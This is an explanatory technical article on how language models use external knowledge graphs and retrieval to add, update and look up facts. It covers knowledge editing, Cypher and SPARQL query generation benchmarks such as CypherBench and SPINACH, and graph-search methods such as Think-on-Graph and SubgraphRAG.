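# Language models with external knowledge graphs: how facts are added, updated and retrieved

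## Facts in a model's weights and facts in a graph

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, and any fact the model can produce without an outside source comes from them. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A knowledge graph is an older way of storing facts, as a set of short statements about named things and the relations between them. A program can search these statements, and a person can correct them one at a time. Many systems now combine the two, so that the graph holds the facts and the model looks them up when it answers. They do so mostly because facts change, and correcting a statement in a graph is easy, while changing a fact in the weights is slower and can cause errors elsewhere in the model.

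### Why a model's facts go out of date

A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, but people keep using the model long afterwards. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model that the company released on 9 June 2026 and will not retire before June 2027. By then the model's newest facts will be about seventeen months old.

A model's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to where its knowledge ends. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and recorded when accuracy dropped to a lower level and stayed there. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026 with a stated cutoff of 30 April, this happened in June. Knowledge can also end well before the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the end of reliable knowledge in OpenAI's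 GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, although its declared cutoff is July 2024.

Recall drops steeply for facts published after a model's knowledge ends. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of July 2026, correctly gave 87% of large US companies' quarterly earnings published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of those published after its knowledge ended. Li and colleagues counted close answers as correct, so some of that 31% is probably good guessing. Models also do not reliably decline to answer when they lack a fact. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-OSS-120B refused only 32% of the questions about events after its knowledge ended.

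A changed fact is arguably a worse problem than a missing one, because the weights still hold the old value and the model may output it with full confidence.

### Three ways to change a fact

Further training adjusts a model's weights using new text, and how well it works depends heavily on that text. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested it on older 7-billion-parameter models, with four-option questions about events of 2024 that came after the models' training data. Mistral-7B scored 27.6% unaided, barely above chance. Further training on the raw Wikipedia text raised its score to 32.0%, while putting relevant passages in the prompt, without further training, raised it to 65.4%. Training on question-and-answer pairs did best, at 81.3%. But a second model had written those pairs from the same event descriptions,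 so the method needs question-and-answer pairs prepared for the material, and some of the gain may come from practice with the format.

Better training text can close much of the gap with retrieval. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes EntiGraph, which generates synthetic text from a small collection of documents and trains the model on it. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about the collection rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, a gain more than 80% as large as the one from retrieval.

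The side effects are harder to avoid. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 models on altered facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then repeated questions that the models had previously answered correctly, about facts up to five links away from the altered ones. About 36% of the answers were now wrong, and errors were most common for facts about frequently mentioned entities. The updates were false and contradicted much of what the models had learned, so true updates might well do less harm, though the harm would have to be far smaller before anyone could make such updates daily.

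Editing particular weights is a narrower intervention. The best-known methods are ROME and MEMIT. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) explains that ROME treats certain layers of the network as stores of keys and values and makes a rank-one change to them (about the simplest algebraic change to a table of weights), and that MEMIT extends the idea to many facts at once. An edited model doesn't need to search when it answers, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight-editing method they tested.

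An external store is any collection of facts or text outside the model that the system consults at answer time. Updating a fact takes one write to the store and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call retrieval from such a store the default way to adapt a model to knowledge it lacks, partly because it works with models whose weights the vendor keeps private.

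Storing facts in an external graph helps only if the model uses the facts it receives. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested several retrieval-based methods with Llama-3.1-8B and measured an average accuracy of only 17%. The model declined to answer 73% of the time, even when it was given the relevant facts. Their best results came from combining ten retrieved facts with extra training that discouraged needless refusals.

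### Triples, graphs and databases

A triple is one fact written as (subject, relation, object). Take an invented company, Orla Labs, and five triples:

```
(Orla Labs, chief executive, Dana Reyes)
(Dana Reyes, born in, Lima)
(Lima, country, Peru)
(Tomas Lind, born in, Oslo)
(Oslo, country, Norway)
```

A knowledge graph is a set of triples like these, with each entity as a node and each relation as a labelled link. Lima occurs in two triples but is a single node, so a program can follow links from Dana Reyes to Peru.

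To answer the question "In which country was the head of Orla Labs born?", the program has to chain three triples. The first links the company to its chief executive, the second links her to her birthplace, and the third links her birthplace to its country, Peru. Researchers call this a multi-hop question.

Then Tomas Lind replaces Dana Reyes. The edit is (Orla Labs, chief executive, Dana Reyes → Tomas Lind). Papers on knowledge editing, such as *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), mark the new object with an asterisk, so the general form is `(s, r, o → o*)`. The right answer to the question is now Norway. Only one triple changed, and the other four are still true.

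The names are invented so that no model has seen Orla Labs in training and a correct answer has to come from the graph. Zheng and colleagues built their test from fictional events set in 2030 to 2035 for a similar reason. If the company were real, the model's weights would probably also hold the name of the old chief executive, and the model might answer with that name instead of the one in the graph.

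The system must first find the node where its search starts. It does this through entity linking, which matches a name in the text to the right node. "Orla Labs" is easy to match here, but it would be harder if the graph held two firms called Orla, or if the question mentioned only "Reyes's old company". The system must also work out that "head" means the relation "chief executive". The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists entity linking, relation matching and graph search as the usual ways to fetch facts from a knowledge graph.

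A graph database is software that stores a graph and answers queries over it. There are two main families. In a property graph, nodes and links can carry their own attributes, such as a name or a date, and programmers commonly query it in a language called Cypher. In an RDF graph (the Resource Description Framework, a web standard) everything is a triple, web-style identifiers stand for the entities and relations, and the query language is SPARQL. Here is the Orla Labs question in both, with the SPARQL prefixes left out:

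```
Cypher
MATCH (:Company {name: "Orla Labs"})-[:CHIEF_EXECUTIVE]->()
      -[:BORN_IN]->()-[:COUNTRY]->(c)
RETURN c.name

SPARQL
SELECT ?c WHERE {
  :OrlaLabs :chiefExecutive ?p .
  ?p :bornIn ?city .
  ?city :country ?c }
```

Either query returns Peru before the edit and Norway after it. Property graphs and RDF graphs differ more when a fact needs a qualification, such as a date. A property graph can record that Lind took over in March by storing the date on the link itself. A plain RDF triple has no room for a fourth item, so the designer has to add more triples that describe the first.

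### Plain text retrieval

Most external stores contain no graph at all. They hold documents, and the usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the documents into passages of manageable length. Yang and colleagues used passages of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with some overlap.
2. Compute an embedding of each passage and store it. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
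3. When a question arrives, embed it too and fetch the passages whose vectors lie nearest. Yang and colleagues fetched twenty, re-scored them with a second model and kept four.
4. Put those passages in the prompt with the question, and let the model answer.

The first two steps are indexing, the work that a system does before anyone asks a question.

This procedure can struggle with the Orla Labs question because the sentence "Tomas Lind was born in Oslo" mentions neither the company nor a country, so its embedding may be far from the question's. Han and colleagues attribute the difficulty to storage, since the index holds each passage independently, with no record of how it relates to the others. A second search can help, so the difficulty comes more from searching only once than from using text. Once the model has read that Lind runs the company, it can search for Lind. Tang and colleagues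 review many systems that alternate between searching and reading in this way.

The change of chief executive causes a separate problem, because last year's press release about Reyes and this year's about Lind both match the question. Murshed (2026) argues in *StaleBench* that a similarity search cannot identify the current version of any fact, since every version matches the entity named in the question. Similarity also does not show whether two statements conflict. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, Yadav (2026) compared stored facts with later statements that either restated or contradicted them. On average, the contradictions were slightly closer to the original (0.81 against 0.80, where 1 means identical). A plausible explanation is that swapping one value changes a sentence less than rephrasing it does. However, the sample had only 54 such pairs, and Yadav's company sells a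 memory product that addresses the problem.

### Four operations on a fact

A graph has an obvious place for a new fact, such as Lind's appointment, but a person or program still has to enter it correctly.

Adding a fact to the graph means writing a new triple without changing the existing ones. If a program adds (Orla Labs, chief executive, Tomas Lind) without removing the triple for the previous chief executive, the graph lists two chief executives for the company, and both queries above return Peru and Norway together.

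Revising a fact changes the object of the existing triple. Lind replaces Reyes in the triple, and the graph keeps no record that Reyes held the job.

Retiring a fact means keeping its triple but marking it as no longer current. It is called supersession when a newer triple replaces the old one. Yadav's system uses a fixed rule for this. If a new triple has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different object, the system closes the old triple, records when it stopped being valid, and adds the new one as current. The rule works for "chief executive" because a company usually has one at a time. With "has an office in", it would retire facts that are still true, because a company that opens an office in a second city usually keeps the first. Somebody therefore has to decide which relations take only one value at a time.

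Deleting a fact removes the triple and puts nothing in its place.

The choice depends on why the stored fact is wrong. Reyes did run Orla Labs, so retiring her triple preserves the answer to "Who ran the company before Lind?" If a clerk had typed the wrong name, there would be no history worth keeping, and the triple could be revised. Deletion suits a false statement with no known replacement, or personal data that the operator must erase. It removes the fact only from the graph, so the source document and the model's weights may still contain it.

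### Four tests of an update

The simplest check after the edit is whether the system returns the new fact. It should answer "Tomas Lind" both to "Who is chief executive of Orla Labs?" and to the paraphrase "Who runs Orla Labs?" Ren and colleagues measure these separately, as reliability for the original wording and generalization for paraphrases.

An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. Here it implies that the head of Orla Labs was born in Norway, although nobody entered that fact. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the term "ripple effects" for such implied changes, and Ren and colleagues measure them under the name "portability". A query over the graph returns the right country because it follows the path through the graph each time. It would give the wrong answer if someone had saved the conclusion as a separate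 triple, such as (Orla Labs, head's country of birth, Peru), because the edit does not change that triple.

An edit should leave unrelated answers unchanged, which the editing literature calls locality. For example, the model should still answer that Dana Reyes was born in Lima and that Lima is in Peru. The 36% of neighbouring answers that went wrong in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are locality failures.

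Finally, the old value should no longer appear as the current one. An answer that gives the superseded value is a stale-fact error. These errors need their own test because a model that refuses to answer fails on recall without making a stale-fact error, so refusals can hide the problem. Yadav ran plain text retrieval with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four sets of changing software facts. The model gave the stale value for 5% to 30% of the questions, depending on the set, when it could decline to answer, and for 15% to 40% when it had to answer.

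A model given the current fact may still answer with an obsolete one if both are retrieved. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models four numbered statements per question and told them that higher numbers were newer. With the current fact and three irrelevant statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the irrelevant statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error gave the obsolete value. Both models are small and no longer recent. The obsolete values were also often true in the real world, while the updates were made up, so what the models learned in training may have favored the obsolete answers too. The same can happen when a company really changes its chief executive, since the model may have learned the old name in training.

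Murshed found a related effect with real facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Two ways of managing a memory returned the same top statement for every test question, but when the statements had no dates, accuracy differed between the two by 29.5 points with one model and 65.6 with another. The other information the system gives the model evidently matters a great deal.

Seven designs for joining a graph to a model differ first in where the facts sit and in what reaches the model:

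| Design | Where the facts sit | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| CypherBench (a benchmark for database queries) | A property graph | A description of the graph's structure, from which the model writes a Cypher query |
| Think-on-Graph and SubgraphRAG | An existing knowledge graph | Triples found near the question's entities, as text |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | A graph extracted from documents, with summaries of its regions | Mainly the summaries, as text |
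| HippoRAG 2 | The original passages, linked through a graph of triples | The highest-ranked passages |
| KEDKG | A graph of corrections beside the model | The corrected facts, as text |
| Zep, with its Graphiti graph | A graph that records when each fact held | Facts with their dates, as text |
| KBLaM | Triples encoded as pairs of vectors | The vectors themselves, inside the model's attention layers |

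## Turning a question into a database query: CypherBench

The most direct way to use a graph database with a language model is to have the model write the queries. A program first reads the graph's schema, which lists the kinds of node, the relations that can link them, each relation's direction and any attributes, such as dates. It puts the schema and the user's question in a prompt, the model writes a query in Cypher or SPARQL, and the database runs the query and computes the answer. The program can show the result as it is or pass it back to the model to turn into a sentence. The model doesn't need to see any of the graph's facts to write the query. For example, if the schema shows that companies have chief executives, the model can write a query that looks up a company's chief executive without knowing who that is.

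For Orla Labs, the schema could look like this:

```
(:Company {name})-[:CHIEF_EXECUTIVE {start_year, end_year}]->(:Person {name})
(:Person)-[:BORN_IN]->(:City {name})
(:City)-[:COUNTRY]->(:Country {name})
```

Given this schema and the question "In which country was the head of Orla Labs born?", the model should write much the same Cypher query as before, with an added line that selects the current chief executive:

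```
MATCH (:Company {name: "Orla Labs"})-[r:CHIEF_EXECUTIVE]->(:Person)
      -[:BORN_IN]->(:City)-[:COUNTRY]->(c:Country)
WHERE r.end_year IS NULL
RETURN c.name
```

The query returns Peru. When Tomas Lind takes over, one statement retires the old fact and adds the new one:

```
MATCH (o:Company {name: "Orla Labs"})
      -[r:CHIEF_EXECUTIVE]->(:Person {name: "Dana Reyes"})
MATCH (new:Person {name: "Tomas Lind"})
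SET r.end_year = 2026
CREATE (o)-[:CHIEF_EXECUTIVE {start_year: 2026}]->(new)
```

The same query now returns Norway, with no need to compute new embeddings or reprocess any documents. The model must include the `WHERE` line, since without it the query returns both countries. If an update introduces a new kind of relation, the program must read the schema again before the model can use that relation.

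The database does the computing, so a query can count, filter and average over any number of triples without putting them in the prompt. *CypherBench* (Feng, Papicchio and Rahman, 2024) gives the example of finding the average height of point guards who have played for the Toronto Raptors. A system that fetches a few similar passages would probably miss some of the players, while a correct query covers every one in the graph. The result is still only as complete as the graph. If a player's height isn't recorded, the average leaves that player out without any indication.

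### The benchmark's graphs and questions

Wikidata's schema is far too large to fit in a prompt. Feng and colleagues counted over 4 million entity types and 12,000 relation types, including at least six for when something started. They therefore chose eleven subjects, including companies, films and basketball, and wrote a small schema for each by hand, which took about four hours per subject. A program then copied all the matching entities and relations from an April 2024 copy of Wikidata into property graphs and standardized the units and dates. The eleven graphs hold 7.8 million entities in total and average 7.5 relation types per graph. Because they are copies, a correction in Wikidata reaches them only when someone runs the conversion again.

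The researchers wrote question templates covering twelve shapes of query, such as a single link, two links that meet at one node, or a comparison between two entities. A program filled the templates with entities and relations from the graphs, producing each question together with its correct query. A language model then reworded the questions to sound natural, and the researchers inspected every test question. The benchmark has over 10,000 questions, with four graphs used for training and the other seven for testing.

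The questions spell each entity's name exactly as the database does. This removes most of the entity linking that a real system would have to do, so the scores probably overstate real-world performance somewhat.

The main measure is execution accuracy, the share of questions for which the model's query returns the right table:

`EX = (1/n) Σ 1[V̂ᵢ = Vᵢ]`

Here n is the number of questions, Vᵢ is the result of the correct query for question i, and V̂ᵢ is the result of the model's query. The bracket counts as 1 if the two tables match, ignoring the order of rows and columns, and as 0 otherwise, with no partial credit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored near zero on questions that required a sorted list of names, because it often included the sort values as an extra column.

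A second measure compares the parts of the graph that the two queries matched, dividing the size of their overlap by the size of their union. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 80.85% on this measure and 61.58% on execution accuracy, so some of its failed queries matched the right part of the graph.

### How far accuracy has moved

In *CypherGuard*, Chen and Ozsoy (2026) ran the same test on two newer models, first with the original prompt and then with a system of rules, examples, checks and retries. Neither model was its maker's strongest by then. One of the researchers works for Neo4j, which makes the graph database that the benchmark uses.

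| Model | Measured by | Model alone | With CypherGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Feng and colleagues | 18.8% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Feng and colleagues | 31.4% | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Feng and colleagues | 41.9% | – |
| GPT-4o | Feng and colleagues | 60.2% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Feng and colleagues | 61.6% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Chen and Ozsoy | 63.4% | 88.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chen and Ozsoy | 71.8% | 94.7% |

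Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone scored ten points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5.4-mini scored twice as high as GPT-4o-mini. CypherGuard then added another 23 to 25 points. Some of this gain may be specific to CypherBench, because the system's rules and examples come from the benchmark's training questions, which follow the same templates as the test questions. On a dataset from Neo4j, with rules and examples rebuilt for it, the gains were only 9.0 and 5.9 points, and the two models reached 56.3% and 62.5%.

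Stronger models do well on CypherBench when given only the schema and some instructions. In *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (Cazzaro, Lennon and Quattoni, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored about 89% this way. The scoring gave credit for partly correct results, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. The same models scored between 63% and 71% on two other benchmarks, Text2GQL-Bench and Zograscope, which suggests that a high score on one set of graphs is a poor predictor of scores on others.

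Some of the remaining errors belong to the benchmarks. Cazzaro and colleagues found a reference query that returned a column nobody had requested, which would make a correct answer count as wrong under exact matching. The effect can be very large. In *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution* (2026), moving to a repaired benchmark with less ambiguous questions raised one system's F1 from 17.5 to 79.0. (F1 is a score out of 100 that falls both when results are missing and when wrong ones appear.)

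### Wrong queries that still run

Feng and colleagues examined 50 wrong queries from GPT-4o and 50 from Llama 3.1 8B and sorted the errors into ten kinds. Three were common in both models: following a relation in the wrong direction, using a name that does not match the intended entity, and matching a pattern that fits the schema but not the question. Llama, the smaller model, also violated the schema much more often, for example by inventing relations.

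Many of these mistakes produce an empty result. If the model writes `HEADED_BY` where the schema has `CHIEF_EXECUTIVE`, or points the arrow from the person to the company, the database finds no match. A program that treats an empty result as an answer could then tell the user that Orla Labs has no chief executive.

A reversed link is harder to notice when both ends have the same type. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the model reversed the relation `subsidiaryOf` when given a question about the newest subsidiary of the Coca-Cola Company, so the query searched for companies that own Coca-Cola. The query still fits the schema because both ends are companies. For a firm that has a parent, the same mistake would return the parent's name as if it were a subsidiary.

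Counts can be wrong even when the query finds the right entities. Chen and Ozsoy give the example of asking how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The graph stores most of these relations twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction counts those countries twice and returns a plausible but wrong number with no error message.

Most failures are of this kind. GPT-5.4-mini's unaided queries ran without an error 93.5% of the time but were correct only 63.4% of the time, so about four in five of its wrong queries ran normally. Some of those returned nothing, which is at least a warning sign.

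The model's own knowledge can also introduce errors into a query. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) describes GPT-4 linking insurance claims directly to policies, as most people would, although the schema placed another entity between them. With a real company, a model might write the old chief executive's name into the query from memory, and the database would then return that person's birthplace instead of the current chief executive's.

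### Company data: SQL against a knowledge graph

Most companies keep their data in tables and query them in SQL, so they need a reason to use a graph. The best-known evidence that graphs help comes from Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*. All three worked for data.world, which sells knowledge-graph software. They asked GPT-4 to answer 43 insurance questions by writing either SQL for a database of 13 tables or SPARQL for a knowledge graph of the same data. Average accuracy was 16.7% with SQL and 54.2% with the graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, accuracy was zero with SQL and between 35% and 39% with the graph.

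Both versions used the same data, since the company's software translated each SPARQL query into SQL and ran it on the original tables. The advantage therefore came from the contents of GPT-4's prompt. The SQL prompt contained only the table definitions, while the graph prompt contained a description of the business's concepts and the relations between them, which people had prepared in advance. A fairer test would have included a similar description in the SQL prompt. The experiment also used a single model, a simple prompt and only a few rows of data per table.

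Models have since become much better at writing SQL. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, reran eleven of the 43 questions for dbt Labs, which sells a rival way of describing company data. GPT-4 had scored 32.7% on these with SQL in 2023. In March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both scored 64.5% with the same raw table definitions, according to dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026). Adding three prepared tables that joined some of the originals raised their scores to 90.0% and 84.1%, respectively. The rerun did not include the knowledge graph, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be today, but it suggests that a good description of the data accounts for much of the knowledge graph's original advantage, whether or not that description is a graph.

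### Live Wikidata

*SPINACH* (Liu, Semnani and colleagues, 2024) tests query writing on all of Wikidata, using 320 questions from a forum where users ask for help with Wikidata queries. It pairs each question with a SPARQL query based on the forum's answer. Wikidata changes constantly, so a fixed answer key would go out of date, but a stored query can be rerun to get the current answer.

Since the schema doesn't fit in a prompt, the system, also called SPINACH, has to explore it. At each step the model chooses one action: search for an entity or relation by name, open an entity's page, look at examples of a relation in use, run a query, or stop. It starts with simple queries and builds on them. If a query returns nothing, the model can test its parts one by one, and if one exceeds Wikidata's 60-second limit, the model can try a simpler version.

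With GPT-4o, SPINACH matched the reference result exactly for 16.4% of the test questions and had an F1 of 45.3. When GPT-4o wrote SPARQL directly, it had an exact match rate of 0.6% and an F1 of 3.9. Think-on-Graph, which follows links outward from the entities in the question, had an F1 of 7.2. These results are from 2024, and newer models would probably do better. The scoring is also more lenient than CypherBench's. *GRASP* (2025), which describes a later system of the same kind, notes that SPINACH's scoring doesn't penalize extra columns. Even so, SPINACH's F1 was at least 38 points higher than any other system's in the comparison, probably because it could learn how Wikidata is organized as it went.

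### Remedies and their costs

Schema pruning means showing the model only the part of the schema that a question is likely to need. CypherBench's eleven graphs are an extreme case, because people pruned the schemas in advance. This makes the query much easier to write, but it takes hours of work per subject, and the model cannot use a relation that was pruned. Adding a simpler vocabulary can also help, without removing any data. In *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, this raised the share of queries that returned all the expected results by 15 percentage points.

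Retrying after an error or an empty result was the most valuable part of CypherGuard. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 10.8 points. When a query returns nothing, the system first reverses the arrows in the query and runs it again. If that fails, it looks up the query's names in the database, suggests replacements such as "United States of America" for "United States", and has the model rewrite the query. This can require up to three more model calls per question, plus several database lookups.

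Retrying queries that return nothing does little about wrong queries that return something. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) studied seven models' answers to questions about UniProt, a public protein database. Retrying on an empty result would have caught only 2.5% of the wrong answers, probably because the models could already run and revise queries before answering, which left few empty results.

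A program can also check a query against the graph's ontology, a formal description of which relations can link which kinds of thing. Allemang and Sequeda added such a check to the insurance benchmark and let GPT-4 repair a rejected query up to three times. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.6%, and the system answered "I don't know" for another 8%, which left about 20% wrong. The check worked much less well on UniProt, where Orzechowski and colleagues found that using the database's official ontology flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers but also 16.8% of the correct ones, partly because the ontology did not match the database's own data. Most of the wrong answers that passed the check followed the wrong path through the graph or applied the wrong filter, which a check of types cannot detect.

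Showing the model similar questions with their correct queries also helps, though someone has to supply these examples. In *PIPE-Cypher* (2026), they raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on an automatically generated company benchmark from 18.9% to 99.3%. The examples must have closely resembled the test questions, so accuracy would probably improve less on ordinary users' questions. Cazzaro and colleagues instead generated practice questions from each graph and trained a small model on them. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 83.0% on CypherBench, about six points below GPT-5.5, and a company can run it on its own machines. But the training is specific to a graph, so the model may need retraining if the schema changes.

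Query templates go furthest in preventing silent errors. People write and test the queries in advance, and the model only picks one and fills in the details. The product that Ganz and Perigaud tested works similarly: the model picks from predefined measures and categories, and fixed code builds the SQL. On the original tables, both 2026 models gave correct answers every time to the eight questions the product covered, and to none of the other three. If a question isn't covered, the user gets an error message instead of a plausible wrong number. But someone has to extend the definitions before the system can answer a new kind of question.

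## Searching outward from the entities in a question: Think-on-Graph and SubgraphRAG

A written query returns nothing useful unless every relation on its path is correct. A program can instead start at the entities mentioned in the question and search the graph around them, which requires neither a schema in the prompt nor a query language. Think-on-Graph has the language model choose which links to follow, one step at a time. SubgraphRAG uses a small trained network to score all the nearby triples at once, and the language model reads only the highest-scoring ones. Both methods search an existing graph, which in most of the experiments was Freebase, a public knowledge graph that has not been maintained since 2016.

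### Think-on-Graph: the model picks the links

The method of Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, is a beam search: it keeps only the few most promising paths and extends each of them by one link per round. The number of paths is the width N, and the maximum number of rounds is the depth D. Sun and colleagues set both to 3. The search runs as follows:

1. The model picks out the entities in the question, and the program finds their nodes. This is the entity linking step.
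2. The program lists the relations attached to each current node, in both directions.
3. The model reads these lists and keeps the N relations that look most useful for the question.
4. The program lists the entities at the other end of those relations.
5. The model keeps the N best entities, so each path is now one link longer.
6. The model judges whether the triples on the paths are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers. If not, the search returns to step 2 from the new entities.

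If the search reaches its maximum depth without enough evidence, the model answers from its parametric knowledge. The queries in steps 2 and 4 are fixed templates, so the model cannot invent a relation or write a query that fails to run, though it can still choose the wrong link.

For "In which country was the head of Orla Labs born?", the search starts at the Orla Labs node. Suppose the graph links this node to the company's chief executive, industry and offices. In the first round, the model keeps only the "chief executive" link, which leads to Dana Reyes. That isn't enough to answer the question, so the second round follows "born in" to Lima, and the third follows "country" to Peru, which the model gives as its answer. A model that has learned where Lima is might stop one round earlier. Sun and colleagues found that about 7% of correct answers combined facts from the graph with the model's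 own knowledge in this way, and roughly another 20% relied on the model's knowledge alone.

Once someone replaces Reyes with Tomas Lind in the graph, the same search goes through Lind and Oslo to Norway, without retraining or a new index. But if the graph keeps Reyes as a former chief executive, step 4 lists both people, and the model needs dates to choose between them. Freebase stores such dates on an unnamed node between the company and the person. Xu, He and colleagues (2024) report in *Generate-on-Graph* that Think-on-Graph tends to drop these nodes as uninformative, and so can lose the path. Storing history this way may therefore make the current fact harder to find.

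### How many model calls the search needs

Each round needs up to N calls to choose relations, up to N calls to choose entities and one call to judge the evidence. There are up to D rounds, and one more call writes the answer:

`maximum calls = D(2N + 1) + 1 = 2ND + D + 1`

With N = D = 3, the formula gives 22 calls, not counting the one that picks the entities out of the question. The Orla Labs search follows a single path, so it needs three calls in each of three rounds and one for the answer, or ten in all. Many searches stop early. The average was 11.2 calls per question on WebQSP and 14.3 on ComplexWebQuestions, the two question sets used in most work of this kind.

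Sun and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the number of model calls. One picks the entities in step 5 at random, which lowers the maximum to ND + D + 1, or 13. This works better than might be expected because the entities at the end of one relation are usually of the same kind and have similar links. With GPT-4, it scored slightly higher than the original method on ComplexWebQuestions (69.5% against 67.6%), though it did worse on most of the other datasets.

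The second way uses a small text-similarity model to make every choice, so the language model is called at most four times. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on a sample of WebQSP fell from 76.2% to 66.3%, and widening the search from three paths to five recovered only 2.2 points. Matching a link's name to the words of the question is evidently not enough to choose the right link.

A search that keeps only three entities per round cannot count or list many things, as a database query can. This is probably one reason Think-on-Graph did poorly on SPINACH's Wikidata questions.

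### SubgraphRAG: a small network scores the triples

Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, take the language model out of the search. Their system, SubgraphRAG, first collects the triples in the neighbourhood of the question's entities. A small neural network then gives each triple a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to help answer the question:

`score = network(question, subject, relation, object, distances)`

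The first four inputs are embeddings. The program computes the entity and relation embeddings in advance, so it only has to embed each new question. It scores each triple independently, so it can compute all the scores in parallel, and the chosen triples can form any shape, not just a single path.

The distances matter because text alone can't always distinguish useful triples from useless ones. (Lima, country, Peru) and (Oslo, country, Norway) look about equally relevant to a question about a country of birth. Which one is useful depends on how each connects to Orla Labs.

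To measure this, the program gives every entity named in the question a 1 and every other entity a 0. In each round, an entity's new value is the average of the previous values of the entities whose links point to it. The program keeps the values from every round. For the five Orla Labs triples, before the change of chief executive, three rounds give:

| Entity | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
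|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orla Labs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dana Reyes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lima | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Peru | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tomas Lind, Oslo, Norway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The position of the 1 shows how many links away the entity is. In a larger graph the values are often fractions, because an entity may have many incoming links. The program repeats the procedure with the links reversed, then joins the values for a triple's subject and object to form the triple's distance features. The network now receives different inputs for the triples about Peru and Norway, so it can learn to score the Peru triple higher.

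The distance features helped most with questions that name several entities. For such questions in ComplexWebQuestions, the network retrieved 56.8% of the triples on the shortest paths to the answer when it had only the embeddings, and 75.4% when it also had the distances.

Nobody had labelled which triples each question needs, so Li and colleagues trained the network to pick out the triples on the shortest paths between the question's entities and its known answers. These substitute labels are imperfect, because a short path can reach the right entity through relations that are irrelevant to the question.

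An update needs little work. When Lind replaces Reyes as chief executive, both names already have embeddings, and the program recalculates the distances for each question. A new person would need one new embedding. But if the graph keeps both chief executives, their triples have the same distances and nearly the same text, so the network will probably pass both to the model. The model can then tell which is current only if the triples it receives include the dates.

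The last choice is how many triples to give the language model. A larger number is more likely to include the needed ones but also adds irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues used 100 by default, which was about 2.3% of the candidates. Going from 100 to 500 raised GPT-4o-mini's score on ComplexWebQuestions from 62.0% to 65.0%, while Llama 3.1 8B did worse as the number grew. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably handle longer lists. The prompt contains the triples as text, the question and one worked example, and the model must use the triples to explain its answer.

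### Accuracy, calls and time

WebQSP has 1,639 test questions that began as Google search suggestions, and about two thirds of the questions need only one link. ComplexWebQuestions has 3,531 test questions, made by extending WebQSP's queries and having people reword the results. About 72% of these need two or more links.

| System | Language model | WebQSP | ComplexWebQuestions | Model calls per question |
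|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | GPT-4 | 67.3% | 46.0% | 1 |
| No graph | GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 42.3% | 1 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-3.5 | 76.2% | 57.1% | about 11 and 14 |
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4 | 82.6% | 67.6% | about 11 and 14 |
| SubgraphRAG, 100 triples | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 57.0% | 1 |
| SubgraphRAG, 500 triples | GPT-4o-mini | 91.2% | 65.0% | 1 |
| SubgraphRAG, 200 triples | GPT-4o | 90.9% | 67.5% | 1 |

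SubgraphRAG does clearly better on WebQSP and about equally well on the harder set, with a small fraction of the calls. The comparison is rough because the language models differ, and because Li and colleagues took Think-on-Graph's scores from its paper after failing to reproduce them with the published code. They also put its number of calls at six to eight, which is lower than the averages its own developers reported. SubgraphRAG's scores count a question as correct if the response contains at least one right answer, even if it also contains wrong ones.

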